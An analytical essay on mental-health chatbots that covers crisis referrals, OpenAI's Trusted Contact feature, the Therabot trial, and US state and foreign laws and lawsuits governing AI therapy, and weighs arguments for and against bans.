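In *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied people on Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app offered. The most common reasons people gave for not using them were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

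Some users also got a brief automated exchange about whatever was stopping them from using a crisis service. When the researchers asked several hours later, these users were 23% more likely to report having used one. Fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up, and those who did may have been coping better. Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot should ask "What might stop you from calling?" after giving the number. This open question is useful because the chatbot can help with many of the obstacles people name. Someone afraid to speak aloud, for example, may be willing to text.

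This evidence comes from a peer-support app and predates today's chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will produce newer figures by requiring companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The companies don't have to report how many of those users contacted the service, and they could raise their counts by showing a crisis line's number more often to people who don't need it.

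A handoff should do more than display a helpline number. The chatbot could connect the user to a crisis counsellor in the same window, pass on a short summary with the user's permission, and stay until the counsellor replied. Nadia then wouldn't have to start over with a stranger. This requires an agreement with a service that has enough counsellors. The chatbot also mustn't announce a handoff until a counsellor has accepted it.

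### Trusted contacts

Some users would rather hear from a friend than call a stranger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If ChatGPT's monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the situation. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

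This is closer to a clinician's response than giving the user a phone number is, because a person decides whether to act and another person is told. The user has also agreed to it in advance. But OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour, while counsellors at the 988 Lifeline ask within about five minutes whether an attempt is already under way. OpenAI describes no step after the message, so a friend who is asleep might not see it until morning.

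People with nobody to nominate can't use the feature, and they may be the ones who rely most on a chatbot. Others might nominate a partner who later becomes abusive. Users can change or remove their contact at any time, so a developer could have the chatbot occasionally ask whether the contact is still the right person.

Human review is also expensive. About 1.35 million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, judging by OpenAI's earlier figures. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of those users, OpenAI would need about 5,600 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of those users had a trusted contact, about 56 would be enough. Making the feature optional protects users' privacy and makes the feature affordable to run.

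Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that under California's SB 1119, a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor. Many parents would want to know, but a teenager may be in distress because of a parent, and a clinician would normally consider that before calling home. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also learn to avoid typing things that would trigger them.

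### What supervision added in the Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot had people ready to intervene. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others waited. Among its users, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%, and both improved more than in the waiting group.

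The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff monitored what Therabot and its users wrote. Staff stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four users.

The trial therefore supports a chatbot with screened users and staff who read the conversations, but people who use a general chatbot have neither safeguard. Because the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, it also can't show how much participants gained from knowing that a research team was looking after them. A trial that compared the same chatbot with and without human monitoring would be more informative, but an ethics board might reasonably refuse to allow it.

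### Laws that require a clinician

US states have taken two main approaches. Some reserve therapy for licensed people, while others allow chatbots to talk with distressed people but require the company to have a crisis procedure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills about chatbots in 37 states in 2026. There is no federal statute on AI therapy, according to Moen.

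*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. But "ban" is too strong a word for some of these laws, as the table shows.

| State | What the law mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Illinois | A licensed professional must conduct any therapy that a company offers |
| Maine | The same, with violations treated as unfair trade practices |
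| Rhode Island | The same, and clinicians may not let AI make therapeutic decisions |
| Vermont | A mental health professional must provide the service, unless it is part of an approved study |
| Colorado | A clinician who uses AI to talk therapeutically with clients must take part in real time, and nobody may present AI as providing psychotherapy |
| Nevada | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI programmed specifically to provide professional mental health care |
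| Tennessee | Companies may not present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal, but must disclose that they are AI and follow rules on data and advertising |
| California (SB 243) | Companion chatbots must have a crisis protocol |

The Illinois and Nevada laws date from 2025. The other five states on Ruder's list acted in 2026, and Colorado's law took effect in August. Sources disagree about when Rhode Island's therapy law takes effect. Moen lists it as in force since June 2026, while *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives January 2027. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

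The Illinois act defines therapeutic communication to include talking with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts and emotions, and offering empathy in response to distress. Licensed professionals may not let AI do any of this with their clients, or let it "detect emotions or mental states". A clinician who used a chatbot to support clients between sessions and warn of suicidal messages would seem to break both rules.

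It is less clear how the act applies to a company that employs no clinicians. The act bars such a company from offering services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health unless a licensed professional conducts them. This ban could cover a chatbot that comforts Nadia. But the act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and a company might argue that its chatbot is more like a self-help book.

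Colorado's act exempts wellness tools that offer journaling, "reflections" or safety planning, as long as they don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. "Reflections" here may mean written exercises rather than the counselling technique. Still, the same reply could count as therapy in one state and wellness in another.

These laws could perversely restrict supervised chatbots more than unsupervised ones. Colorado requires a clinician to participate in real time, and reading the conversation afterwards doesn't count. Clinicians there couldn't offer a treatment monitored that way, although they could help to study one under an ethics board. A general chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy could have the same conversation with nobody reading it.

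### Laws that require a protocol

Moen counts 12 companion chatbot laws in 11 states, including California and New York. All of them require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to MultiState, several states define companion chatbots partly by whether they ask emotional or personal questions unprompted. A developer who instructs a chatbot to ask open questions about feelings might therefore bring it under these laws.

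California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, which may include general-purpose chatbots. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

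SB 243 is awkwardly worded for anyone who wants a chatbot to ask direct risk questions. It requires companies to report on protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer could read this as requiring the chatbot to show a phone number and drop the subject. Legislators probably didn't intend this, because the law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and those methods generally involve asking. A developer should get legal advice before removing direct risk questions.

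California also came close to requiring a clinician. SB 903 would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy. It passed its final votes 74 to 1 and 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). An earlier California law, AB 489, still forbids companies to imply that a licensed professional is behind an AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

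### Regulators and other countries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that use. A company can usually avoid this regulation by describing its chatbot as a wellness product. Colorado's act exempts products that the FDA has cleared, but only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so a chatbot cleared to treat depression wouldn't qualify.

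Britain, too, treats mental health software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A law like Illinois's would be harder to write there, because "counsellor" and "psychotherapist" aren't legally protected titles. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require a clinician for a chatbot that offers comfort.

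In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a stronger protocol for humanlike chatbots. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The proposal would require a human who can act, though not necessarily a clinician. Most US laws have no such requirement.

### What the lawsuits can settle

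Families have sued chatbot companies after several deaths. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026), a report on an anonymous website, says that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle two such cases on sealed terms. One was over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. A federal judge had earlier let the family of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer argue, in a Florida case against Character.AI over his death, that the chatbot was a defective product.

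The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, have sued OpenAI, which has denied responsibility. SB 1119 is named after him.

In a malpractice case, a court would decide whether a clinician did what a competent colleague would have done. In a product case, it decides whether the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings inadequate, so it could find a chatbot defective without deciding whether its company owed the user anything like a therapist's care. If the parties settle, the court decides neither question. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another weakness of relying on lawsuits, because people with claims against a bankrupt company may have to compete with its other creditors, whereas therapists usually carry malpractice insurance.

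### Whether only clinicians should use the technique

Supporters of a ban argue that chatbots take advantage of the trust people place in therapists. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "active listening". Someone who believes the claim may disclose an intention to die and expect a psychologist's response. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, argues for SB 903 on the grounds that trained professionals, not algorithms, should deliver mental health care.

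In a health advisory in November 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, because neither the evidence nor the regulation was good enough to ensure safety. But the APA doesn't oppose every use of chatbots, and it worked with OpenAI on Trusted Contact.

Therapists also have a financial interest in the outcome. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 903* (2026) lists the state's association of marriage and family therapists as the source of the bill. The association may still be right, since therapists know what can happen after a disclosure, but their financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that a ban would leave patients better off.

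Opponents of a ban can point out that many people have no therapist to go to. DHInsights reports that 47% of Americans live in areas with a shortage of mental health workers, and Padilla's office acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Elsewhere the shortage is far worse. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Banning therapy chatbots wouldn't create more therapists, so some people would go without help and others would turn to general chatbots, which nobody designed as treatment.

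A ban would also do little about secrecy, because teenagers who already hide their chatbot use are unlikely to become more open about it once it is illegal. About one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 use chatbots for mental health support, according to a Harvard survey that DHInsights describes, and most of them have not told a parent or doctor.

In *Relational Mediators*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at using a chatbot and a therapist together, whereas both sides tend to compare the two working alone. They interviewed 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups in China, including LGBTQ+ people. Clients described having to educate their therapists about their identities and finding it hard to stay open between sessions. Quan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could help a client find words for a feeling and bring it to the next session. These are design ideas based on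 interviews, and there is no evidence yet that clients would do better. But a client who disclosed something to the chatbot could discuss it with a therapist who already expected to see them again.

A strict requirement for real-time supervision would rule out much of this. Vermont's approach is less restrictive, since professionals there may use AI that meets health privacy rules if they first review and approve the service. It would also be reasonable to let a company offer a listening chatbot without a clinician in every conversation, if a trained person could take over within minutes. Such a service would cost far more to run than a chatbot that displays a phone number, and a company that can't afford it should be more careful about what it encourages people to disclose.
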